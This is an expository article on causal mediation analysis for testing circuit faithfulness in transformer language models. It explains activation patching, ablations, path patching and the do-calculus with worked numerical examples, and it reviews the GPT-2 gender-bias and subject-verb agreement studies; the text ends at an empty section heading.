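# Causal mediation analysis as a framework for circuit faithfulness in language models

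## What are mediation, interventions and circuits in a language model?

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Epidemiologists developed much of it to answer questions such as whether smoking causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure or also by other routes. Since 2020 researchers have also applied it to language models, where the cause is the prompt, the outcome is the model's prediction of the next word, and the mediators are parts of the network.

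Causal mediation analysis is used to find out which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. In probing, an older method, researchers train a small classifier to predict some property of the text from the model's internal numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may never use it, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In mediation analysis, the experimenter changes the internal numbers and sees whether the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by how its parts work, use such experiments to test whether a circuit, a small portion of the model, is responsible for a behaviour.

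### The transformer as a causal graph

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a probability for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in between in a form that later work on circuits has largely adopted.

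An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The model then applies a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Each layer computes something from the current residual stream and adds the result back into it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, called the logits, and a normalising step converts the logits into probabilities.

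An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. (An MLP layer works on each position separately.) The usual description of a transformer joins the heads' results together and multiplies them by a single matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as running each head on its own and summing the outputs. If x is the residual stream on entry to an attention layer and h₁, h₂, … are its heads, the stream on exit is

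x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

Much of the research on circuits relies on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*), for a total of 144 heads.

Because the structure is additive, an experimenter can replace one head's contribution with a different vector and let everything after it recompute as usual. Additivity also means that no single head is a bottleneck, because the residual stream carries information around it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this route the bypass and note that every mediator in a transformer has one. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer.

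A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another, with no loops. In medicine, researchers have to justify their graph from background knowledge, and they may get it wrong. For a neural network, the graph is already known. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a model's computation graph, the record of which quantity feeds into which, is by definition the full causal graph from input to output.

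The full graph is too large to serve as an explanation, so researchers have to decide how finely to divide it and which parts to keep. A node can be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, ideally ones a person can interpret. A part's activation is its output on a particular prompt, and a "component" is any such part whose activation an experimenter can overwrite.

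### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or may strengthen or weaken the drug. The drug therefore affects recovery both through its own action and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

Let A be the treatment, with value a for taking the drug and a' for not taking it, and let M be the amount of aspirin and Y the patient's health afterwards. Comparing people who happen to take the drug with people who don't would mislead, since the first group may have been sicker to begin with. We need to know what happens when somebody sets the treatment from outside. Pearl's do-operator, written do(A = a), represents this by replacing the mechanism that normally determines A with the constant value a and leaving every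 other mechanism unchanged. In the causal graph, this deletes only the arrows that point into A. *Causality, mediation and time* gives Pearl's term for this step, "surgery". Variables downstream of A, such as headaches and aspirin, still respond in their usual way.

Y(a) is then the outcome under do(A = a), and M(a) is the aspirin intake under the same intervention. The notation Y(a, M(a')) combines two interventions. It stands for the outcome when the treatment is a but the mediator has the value it would have had under a'. In the example, the patient takes the drug and yet takes only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it. (If the two arguments match, nothing new happens: Y(a, M(a)) is the same as Y(a), because the second intervention sets the aspirin to the level it would have reached anyway.)

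With this notation the effects are short to write:

- **Total effect:** Y(a) − Y(a'). Give the drug, let patients take aspirin as they please, and compare with no drug.
- **Natural direct effect:** Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'). Give the drug, but keep each patient's aspirin at its no-drug level.
- **Natural indirect effect:** Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'). Withhold the drug, but give each patient the aspirin he would have taken because of it.

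Each formula applies to one patient, and averaging over patients gives the effect in a population. Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced this definition of the direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, where they called it the "pure" direct effect. Pearl kept the definition but renamed it the "natural" direct effect, as Robins and Richardson (2010) recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*.

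The same name can refer to different quantities in this literature, so it is safer to compare formulas. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "pure indirect effect" for what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. They use "natural indirect effect" for Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), which starts from the treated patient rather than the untreated one and can differ from Pearl's quantity.

These effects are called "natural" to distinguish them from "controlled" ones. To find a controlled direct effect, an investigator fixes everyone's aspirin at the same dose and compares drug with no drug. This doesn't require knowing how much aspirin any patient would otherwise have taken. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the aspirin blocks the route through aspirin, but fixing a variable can't block the drug's own action while leaving the aspirin route open. For this reason, Pearl wrote in 2000 that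 the idea of an indirect effect had no operational meaning. In 2001 he solved the problem by switching paths instead of fixing variables, so that the outcome receives the old value of the treatment along one path and the new value of the mediator along the other.

Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if he is given a drug, and the drug works only when taken with aspirin. He recovers if treated, so the total effect is large. His natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, his natural indirect effect is zero too, and the recovery comes entirely from the combination. Pearl shows that the two effects do sum to the total in linear systems, but that result does not cover transformers, which are nonlinear.

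### Why a model is easier to study than a patient

In medicine, the mixed term Y(a, M(a')) is hard to observe. A doctor would have to treat a patient while knowing how much aspirin that same patient would have taken untreated. A randomised trial doesn't reveal this, because its two groups consist of different people. Researchers would need to test the same patients twice, which Pearl notes is rarely feasible. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient goes through both conditions, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions if the experimenters control only the exposure.

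Nobody can observe what would have happened to a person under a treatment other than the one they received. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Epidemiologists rely on assumptions about these unobserved outcomes, and a false assumption can go undetected. For example, Robins and Richardson construct a case in which a standard causal model gives the wrong natural direct effect, but no experiment on treatment, mediator and outcome could reveal the error.

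Vig and colleagues applied the aspirin example to language models, with a neuron in place of the aspirin. The input influences the neuron, which influences the output. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on the input a' and stores a component's activation, M(a'), then runs the model on a, overwrites the component with the stored activation, and records Y. The weights are the same in both runs, and nothing apart from the stored activation carries over from the first to the second. The fundamental problem therefore doesn't arise, and Y(a, M(a')), which is hypothetical in medicine, can be computed.

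That determines the value of an effect for one pair of inputs and one component, but not whether those inputs represent the behaviour well or whether the component was a sensible unit to pick.

### Clean and counterfactual prompts

In a language model, a and a' are prompts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers" to study how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Let "The teacher" be the clean input a, the prompt on which the behaviour under study occurs. In this example, the behaviour is a preference for "is" over "are". "The teachers" is the counterfactual input a', which supplies the replacement activations. Other papers call a' the corrupted or patch input.

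The experimenter also needs a metric Y, a single number that summarises the output. A suitable one here is

Y = log P("is") − log P("are"),

which is positive when the model favours the singular verb. (Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.) The same number is also the difference between the two words' logits, since the normalising constant cancels.

The choice of a' determines which effect the experiment measures. These two prompts differ in little except grammatical number, so the total effect Y(a) − Y(a') is the effect of number on the choice of verb. If a component helps the model recognise that a verb may come next, and does so equally for both prompts, its activation is nearly the same in the two runs and patching it changes almost nothing. The model may well need that component to produce any sensible verb, but the component does not carry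 the difference between singular and plural. Patching it might have a large effect if the counterfactual prompt were less similar, for example if it contained no noun.

Some invented numbers make the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the mediator M is one attention head, and four runs of the model give these results:

| Prompt | Activation of the head | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher | its own | Y(a) = 3 |
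| The teachers | its own | Y(a') = −2 |
| The teachers | from "The teacher" | Y(a', M(a)) = 1 |
| The teacher | from "The teachers" | Y(a, M(a')) = −1 |

The total effect is 5. The natural indirect effect through the head is 1 − (−2) = 3, and the natural direct effect is −1 − (−2) = 1. The remaining unit arises only when the head and the rest of the model both have their clean values, as with the patient who needed the drug and aspirin together. The "direct" effect covers every route from prompt to output that avoids this one head, even those through other heads and the MLP layers.

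### Circuits

Wang and colleagues define a circuit C as a subgraph of the model's computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and its edges are the connections between them. The rest of the model is the circuit's complement. Wang and colleagues study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they attribute most of this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues propose circuits of sparse autoencoder features, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others promote the matching verb form.

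A list of components with large indirect effects does not establish a claim of this kind. Each effect is measured by patching one component while the rest of the model runs normally, but the components of a circuit are supposed to produce the behaviour together. The mediator M can also be a set of components, so an experimenter can intervene on the whole circuit or its whole complement at once. If the circuit is responsible for the choice between "is" and "are", the preference for "is" after "The teacher" should remain when the experimenter overwrites the complement and disappear when the experimenter overwrites the circuit. The faithfulness score is based on the first of these expectations. The entire model would pass that test trivially, so a circuit is informative only if it is also much smaller than the model. Researchers want to use the mediation framework to decide, from interventions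 like these, whether a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour.

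## How is a patching or ablation experiment written as a causal effect?

Every effect in the mediation framework is a difference between two of four outputs, because the model can run on either prompt with the component's activation from either one. For the attention head and the invented numbers in the "teacher" example, the four runs have these names:

| Run | Input | Head's activation | Output |
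| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | a | M(a) | Y(a) = 3 |
| Noised | a | M(a') | Y(a, M(a')) = −1 |
| Denoised | a' | M(a) | Y(a', M(a)) = 1 |
| Counterfactual | a' | M(a') | Y(a') = −2 |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe noising as a way to find what breaks the behaviour and denoising as a way to find what restores it. As differences between runs, the effects are:

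- **Noising effect:** Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = 3 − (−1) = 4.
- **Denoising effect:** Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') = 1 − (−2) = 3.
- **Direct effect, head at its clean value:** Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) = 3 − 1 = 2.

This direct effect differs from the earlier one of 1, where the head keeps its counterfactual value, because the experimenter can get from the counterfactual run to the clean one in two ways. Changing the prompt first and then the head gives 1 + 4, while changing the head first and then the prompt gives 3 + 2. Both add up to the total effect of 5, and Pearl proved that this holds in nonlinear systems as well as linear ones. The noising and denoising effects differ by 1 here, which is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

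### Necessary and sufficient components

Two toy models show how much the results of noising and denoising can differ. Suppose the output depends only on a component M and a bypass B, which stands for every route around M. Both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Patching changes only M, so B always takes its value from the input prompt.

In the AND model, the output is 1 only if M and B are both 1. In the noised run, M is 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and the noising effect is 1. In the denoised run, M is 1 but B is still 0, so the output stays at 0 and the denoising effect is 0.

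In the OR model, the output is 1 if either M or B is 1. Noising M doesn't change the output, because B keeps it at 1. Denoising M restores the output completely. The last row of the table adds a model whose output is the average of M and B.

| Model | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a') | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
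| M OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (M + B) / 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR circuits to argue that experiments in only one direction can miss parts of a circuit. They suggest that AND structures can occur in a transformer when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when a backup head can do another head's job.

They interpret a noising effect as evidence that a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and a denoising effect as evidence that it is sufficient to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score candidate answers, uses the same labels. Both terms have a weaker meaning here than in logic. A component is "necessary" if the behaviour fails without it while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. In the OR model, M fails this test, although removing both M and B would eliminate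 the output.

"Sufficient" needs a similar qualification, because the denoised run already contains everything the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". If part of the model identifies that the answer should be a country, it does so for both prompts. Restoring another component may bring back "Germany" only because that part is already identifying the answer as a country.

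A restored activation contains the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when it receives both words. The counterfactual prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of "Peace" destroys the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects both words, but denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". An experimenter who only denoised would therefore find the neuron and miss the head it depends on.

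### Why one run can have several names

Pearl's formulas for the natural effects start from a reference input. In a drug trial "no drug" is the obvious reference, but with two prompts either one will do. Swapping a and a' in the formulas changes what a run measures:

| Run | Counterfactual prompt a' as reference | Clean prompt a as reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoised, Y(a', M(a)) = 1 | Natural indirect effect: 1 − (−2) = 3 | Natural direct effect: 1 − 3 = −2 |
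| Noised, Y(a, M(a')) = −1 | Natural direct effect: −1 − (−2) = 1 | Natural indirect effect: −1 − 3 = −4 |

Denoising measures the natural indirect effect, and so does noising if the clean prompt becomes the reference. The indirect effect is then −4 because patching lowers the metric, and reversing the sign gives the noising effect of 4.

Some authors keep a' as the reference throughout and need a separate name for the noising effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins and Greenland defined a "total indirect effect" alongside their "pure" direct effect. The total indirect effect is the total effect minus the pure direct effect, here 5 − 1 = 4, which equals the noising effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this same quantity the natural indirect effect.

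### The formulas in four studies

Four studies that shaped the use of mediation analysis in language models all use the noised run, in which the model receives the original prompt and activations from a changed prompt are inserted. Their formulas look different because they use different metrics and signs. Below, m stands for each study's own metric.

Vig and colleagues ran prompts such as "The nurse said that" (a) and inserted activations from "The man said that" (a'). Their metric m is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". They reported the proportional change, m(a, M(a'))/m(a) − 1, because the ratio varies greatly from prompt to prompt. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applies the same formula to subject-verb agreement, where m is the probability of the verb form that is wrong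 for the original subject divided by the probability of the right one.

Marks and colleagues measure the effect as the patched output minus the clean output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, average this difference over many pairs of prompts and then take the absolute value of the average. They call the result the component's contribution, and note that a definition based on denoising would be equally valid.

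| Study | Effect of a component | Value if patching weakens the original preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vig and colleagues | average of m(a, M(a'))/m(a) − 1 | positive |
| Finlayson and colleagues | average of m(a, M(a'))/m(a) − 1 | positive |
| Marks and colleagues | m(a, M(a')) − m(a) | positive |
| Kramár and colleagues | absolute value of the average of m(a, M(a')) − m(a) | positive, whatever the direction |

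Damage to a behaviour gives a positive number because m rises as the original preference weakens. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) explains that if a neuron carries useful information about agreement, inserting its value from a sentence with the opposite number should make the wrong verb form more likely. For "The teacher", Marks and colleagues' metric is −Y. They also reverse the order of subtraction used in the noising effect, so the two reversals cancel and their indirect effect is exactly Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')).

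The same experiment can look very different when effects are measured as ratios instead of differences. For a single prompt, a noising effect of d in log-probability units equals e^d − 1 in the ratio formula. The head with a noising effect of 4, out of a total effect of 5, has an indirect effect of about 54 and a total effect of about 147 on the ratio scale. It accounts for 80% of the total on the logarithmic scale but 36% on the ratio scale.

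Vig and colleagues measure the direct effect with the denoised run. They change the prompt from "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", hold the neuron at its value for the original prompt, and compare the result with the original output, Y(a). A researcher who says denoising measures the indirect effect would use the same run but subtract Y(a'), the normal output for "The man said that", instead of Y(a).

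### Ablations as interventions

An ablation also replaces an activation in the clean run, but the replacement need not come from a chosen counterfactual prompt. In do-notation the common versions are:

- **Zero ablation:** do(M = 0).
- **Mean ablation:** do(M = m̄), where m̄ is the component's average activation over a dataset.
- **Resample ablation:** do(M = M(x')), where x' is another prompt, often one drawn at random from a dataset.

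In each case the effect is the clean output minus the ablated output, for example Y(a) − Y(a, 0).

Resample ablation fits the mediation framework because each drawn prompt x' serves as a counterfactual input. Y(a) − Y(a, M(x')) is therefore an ordinary noising effect, which the experimenter can average over many draws. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes a similar construction for people, a direct effect for which investigators draw the mediator from any distribution they choose. The natural direct effect is the special case in which they use the distribution the mediator has under the baseline treatment.

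Zero and mean ablation may insert a value that no input produces. Suppose a head's activation is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. Its mean is 0, a value it never takes. A natural indirect effect requires a second input a' for which M(a') is the replacement value. Without one, Y(a') and Y(a', M(a)) are undefined, and there is no total effect to divide into direct and indirect parts. Kramár and colleagues exclude zero and mean ablation from their definition for this reason. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that the mean ablation in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small leaves the denoising effect and the interaction undefined.

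The output after mean ablation can differ from the average output after resampling. If a head's activation is 1 or −1 equally often and the later layers square it, mean ablation gives 0² = 0, while resampling gives 1 every time.

Zero is sometimes a natural value. A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on most inputs, so setting one feature to zero may be the same as patching it from a prompt on which it is inactive. Marks and colleagues use zero when they have a single prompt with no counterfactual. Zeroing many features at once is less likely to be equivalent to patching, since one prompt would have to leave all of them inactive.

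Finlayson and colleagues set attention heads to zero in an appendix and interpret the result as Pearl's "controlled indirect effect". This label is wrong, since Pearl argues that no such effect exists. Zeroing a head can instead give a controlled direct effect, Y(a, 0) − Y(a', 0), the effect of changing the prompt while the head's output is held at zero.

Zero and mean ablation are still well-defined interventions that show what happens when a component's usual contribution is missing. But later layers may respond to an unfamiliar value in ways that have little to do with the behaviour under study. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this as an argument for inserting activations from real inputs, on the grounds that zeros and means take the model too far from activations that can occur. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly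 more principled than zero ablation, since zero usually has no special meaning for a component, but they generally recommend noising and denoising with a counterfactual prompt. The type of ablation can also change a circuit's faithfulness score.

### Path patching

Overwriting a component changes what every later component receives from it. Suppose patching head A changes the output and also changes a later head B. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two arrangements look the same under ordinary patching. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change A's signal to B and leave it unchanged everywhere else.

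Path patching does this. Wang and colleagues introduced it for connections between attention heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from input to output. They explain it with a small network that has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and connections that skip each layer:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input reaches the output by four paths, one for each x on the right-hand side. Giving each path its own copy of the input produces

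G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies of the input are equal, this is the original network. To patch only the path through f₀ and then f₁, the experimenter sets x₃ to the counterfactual input and leaves the other three clean.

As a numerical example, suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. The clean input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0.

| Intervention | Output | Loss |
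| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3² + 2 + 1 = 12 | 0 |
| Patch f₀ everywhere | 1² + 0 + 1 = 2 | 10 |
| Patch only the path from f₀ to f₁ | 1² + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 |
| Patch only the path from f₀ straight to the output | 3² + 0 + 1 = 10 | 2 |

Ordinary patching gives f₀ an effect of 10. Path patching adds that 8 of those units pass through f₁.

Pearl defined this type of quantity in 2001 as a path-specific effect. An investigator selects some arrows in a causal graph, and each variable receives changed values along those arrows and reference values along the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the output of path patching matches Pearl's definition when the clean input is the reference. Noising a component is the special case where the selected paths are all the paths through it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for denoising, where the counterfactual input is the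 reference.

In studies of people, path-specific effects are often impossible to recover. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) recounts the exact condition, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl found in 2005. In a graph without hidden variables, and under Pearl's usual assumptions, the effect is recoverable if and only if there is no "recanting witness", a variable directly affected by the treatment that lies on both a selected path and an unselected one. The layer f₀ is a recanting witness for the path from f₀ to f₁, because f₁ must receive its counterfactual value while the output receives its clean value. A patient's body can't be in two states at once, but in a model an experimenter can compute f₀ twice and send one value to f₁ and the other to the output. This matters for transformers because, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe, the residual stream creates a recanting witness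 for every component.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an explanation of induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, a model can predict "athan" because the name appeared earlier. One hypothesis was that the content an induction head copies depends only on the token at the position it attends to, and that this token reaches the head without passing through any first-layer head. Overwriting all the other paths into the copied content gave a score of 64.1%. A score of 100% means that the model's loss on every token is unchanged, and 0% means that the hypothesis is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter.

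The score rose to 86.2% when the same token could also arrive through the first-layer heads. This comparison would not have been possible with ordinary patching, because the first-layer heads also help determine where an induction head attends. Overwriting them would have changed both where the head attends and what it copies.

### Do-notation and the do-calculus

The expression do(M = m) describes an intervention. The do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, is a method for working out the result of an intervention from other data when the intervention is impossible to carry out. For instance, epidemiologists may have records of who smoked and who fell ill, but they can't order people to smoke.

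Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states three rules. Write P(y | do(x), z) for the probability of outcome y when somebody sets X to x and then observes that Z equals z. Leaving out additional observed variables, the rules are:

1. **Drop an observation:** P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x)), if Z gives no further information about Y once X is set.
2. **Replace an action with an observation:** P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x), z), if Z and Y are related only through Z's own effect on Y.
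3. **Drop an action:** P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x)), if setting Z has no effect on Y once X is set.

Pearl expresses each condition as a test on the causal graph with certain arrows deleted. An analyst applies the rules until no "do" is left, and can then estimate the result from passive observations. Two proofs in 2006 established that the rules are complete for this task, so if the rules cannot remove the "do", the data don't determine the effect. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) confirm this for the standard problems in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, but prove that completeness fails when the available data can be any collection of observational and experimental distributions.

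Experimenters who have a neural network's weights don't need these rules. As Pearl notes, the result of an intervention is easy to compute from a fully specified model.

Even if researchers could see every activation, they would still need to intervene. Kivva and colleagues note that researchers can always calculate causal effects from observational data if they observe every variable in the graph. But their framework also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Networks violate this assumption because the prompt determines M, so normal runs never combine prompt a with a different activation M(a'), as a noised run does.

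Pearl points out that the natural direct effect is a counterfactual quantity and not a do-expression. In a network, however, M(a'), the mediator's value under input a', is already a stored list of numbers when the second run begins, so Marks and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues can write their patching effects in ordinary do-notation.

The experimenter still has to decide which effect is worth computing. This means choosing the prompts, the metric, the size of the components, the direction of patching, the replacement value and how to combine results from different prompts. If patching a component changes the metric by +2 on half of the prompt pairs and by −2 on the other half, Kramár and colleagues' definition gives it a contribution of 0, because they average before taking the absolute value. Taking absolute values first would give 2. Causal theory makes both numbers precise but doesn't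 determine which better describes the component's importance.

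## What did Vig et al. and Finlayson et al. measure with mediation analysis?

In 2020 Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to locate the parts of GPT-2 that carry gender stereotypes about occupations. A year later Finlayson and colleagues applied the same formulas to subject-verb agreement. Both studies measured the effects of components without defining circuit faithfulness. But Vig and colleagues also overwrote whole sets of components at once, and one of those experiments comes close to a faithfulness test.

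### Two ways to change the prompt

Vig and colleagues' first edit, set-gender, replaces an occupation with a word of the less expected gender, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". Their metric m divides the probability of the unexpected pronoun by that of the expected one, so an unbiased model would score 1. They give this example:

| Prompt | P("he") | P("she") | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
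| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Only part of this number is bias, because "he" is the natural pronoun for a man. A model that scored 1 on the nurse prompt and 13.1 on the edited one would have no bias about nurses, but its total effect would still be 12.1.

The researchers used this edit to study neurons. They made 2,873 prompts by putting 169 occupations into 17 templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … cried because". A neuron here is one number in the vector that represents the occupation word at a given layer.

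For attention heads, Vig et al. used a second edit, swap-gender, which changes "she" to "he" or the reverse. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The metric is the probability of the continuation "was screaming", which fits better if "she" is the farmer, divided by the probability of "was caring", which fits better if "she" is the nurse. The prompts came from Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences for testing gender bias in pronoun interpretation.

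The mediator in these experiments is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, rather than the head's whole output. Vig and colleagues overwrote only these weights, which changes how much the head takes from each word but not what information it would take.

They ran both experiments on five sizes of GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. The last three columns give the average total effects.

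| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Winobias | Winogender | Occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, random weights | 117M | 12 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distil | 82M | 6 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 117M | 12 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 345M | 24 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| Large | 774M | 36 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| XL | 1,558M | 48 | 25 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

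The randomly initialized model shows almost no effect, so the bias comes from training. On Winobias and Winogender, larger models mostly show larger effects, but on the occupation prompts the effect has little relation to model size.

For Winobias and Winogender, the researchers dropped every prompt with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. In GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 Winobias prompts and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249, so the results for attention heads describe prompts on which the model already shows the bias. In the occupation data, stereotypically female jobs dominate the average, with a mean total effect of 129 in GPT-2 small, compared with 15 for stereotypically male jobs.

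### How few components reproduce the effect?

Vig and colleagues overwrote the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on Winobias and found that a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. In the example they illustrate, one of the three strongest heads attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after that candidate, and the third to the other candidate.

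Vig et al. then looked for a small set of heads with the same effect as all 144 together. They used a greedy search, which starts with the head that has the largest individual effect and repeatedly adds whichever head increases the joint effect most. Ten heads were enough, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. The four smaller models needed between 6% and 8% of their heads on Winobias, and 4% or 5% on Winogender.

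This is the experiment that anticipates faithfulness. For a set S of heads, it measures

m(a, S(a'))/m(a) − 1

and compares the result with the same quantity for all the heads. Only the heads in S carry information from the changed prompt, while the other heads and the rest of the model run on the original one. A faithfulness test likewise checks whether a small set of components can do the work of a much larger one.

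It falls short of a faithfulness test in two ways. First, it targets only the joint effect of the heads' attention weights, while the whole model's behaviour also depends on the word embeddings and the MLP layers. Second, it produces a count of heads rather than a score that someone could compute for any proposed circuit.

Ten heads match the effect of the full set, but some of the other 134 may still make sizeable contributions. Vig and colleagues report that many heads reduce the effect, so the contributions of those 134 can cancel out.

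The researchers ranked neurons by their individual effects and overwrote the top-ranked ones together, since a greedy search would have taken too long. In GPT-2 small, overwriting about 4% of neurons reproduced the total effect, and 57% of these neurons were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it.

The 4% figure is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems. The two prompts differ in one word, and overwriting that word's whole embedding is the same as replacing the word. The embedding layer alone must therefore reproduce the full effect in any model of this design. In GPT-2 small, that layer holds about 8% of the neurons, since it is one of 13 layers with 768 neurons each. The search found a set about half that size. The ten heads are better evidence of concentration, because nothing similar guarantees that a few heads will suffice.

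The same regions stood out under three alternative metrics, including the difference between the two normalised probabilities, although the effects were less concentrated in absolute terms. The pattern for heads also appeared in two other language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Results for BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, varied with the method of scoring the continuations.

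### Single effects and joint effects

The researchers also added up the effects of overwriting each neuron separately and compared the sum with the effect of overwriting all of them at once:

| | Distil | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of single-neuron effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Joint effect | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

The joint effect must equal the total effect, since replacing every neuron's value for "nurse" with its value for "man" has the same effect as changing the prompt. The sums of the neurons' individual effects are far smaller, and Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another.

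However, much of the gap could come from the ratio scale. Suppose 1,000 neurons each raise the logarithm of m by 0.00473, and these increases add up. Each neuron alone has an effect of e^0.00473 − 1, or about 0.0047, and the thousand single effects sum to about 4.7. Together the neurons raise the logarithm by 4.73, which gives a joint effect of e^4.73 − 1, or about 112. The neurons in this example don't interact on the logarithmic scale, yet the two totals differ almost as much as the real ones for GPT-2 small. The published figures are averages over many prompts and can't be converted exactly to a logarithmic scale, so we can't tell from them how much of the synergy would remain on that scale.

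For heads, the sum of the individual effects differs from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues infer that heads act mostly independently and capture different aspects of the bias. But the effects in the head experiments are much smaller than those in the neuron experiments. When m rises by 25%, its logarithm rises by 0.22, so the relative and logarithmic scales nearly agree. The contrast between cooperative neurons and independent heads may therefore be partly due to the different effect sizes in the two datasets.

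### When do direct and indirect effects add up?

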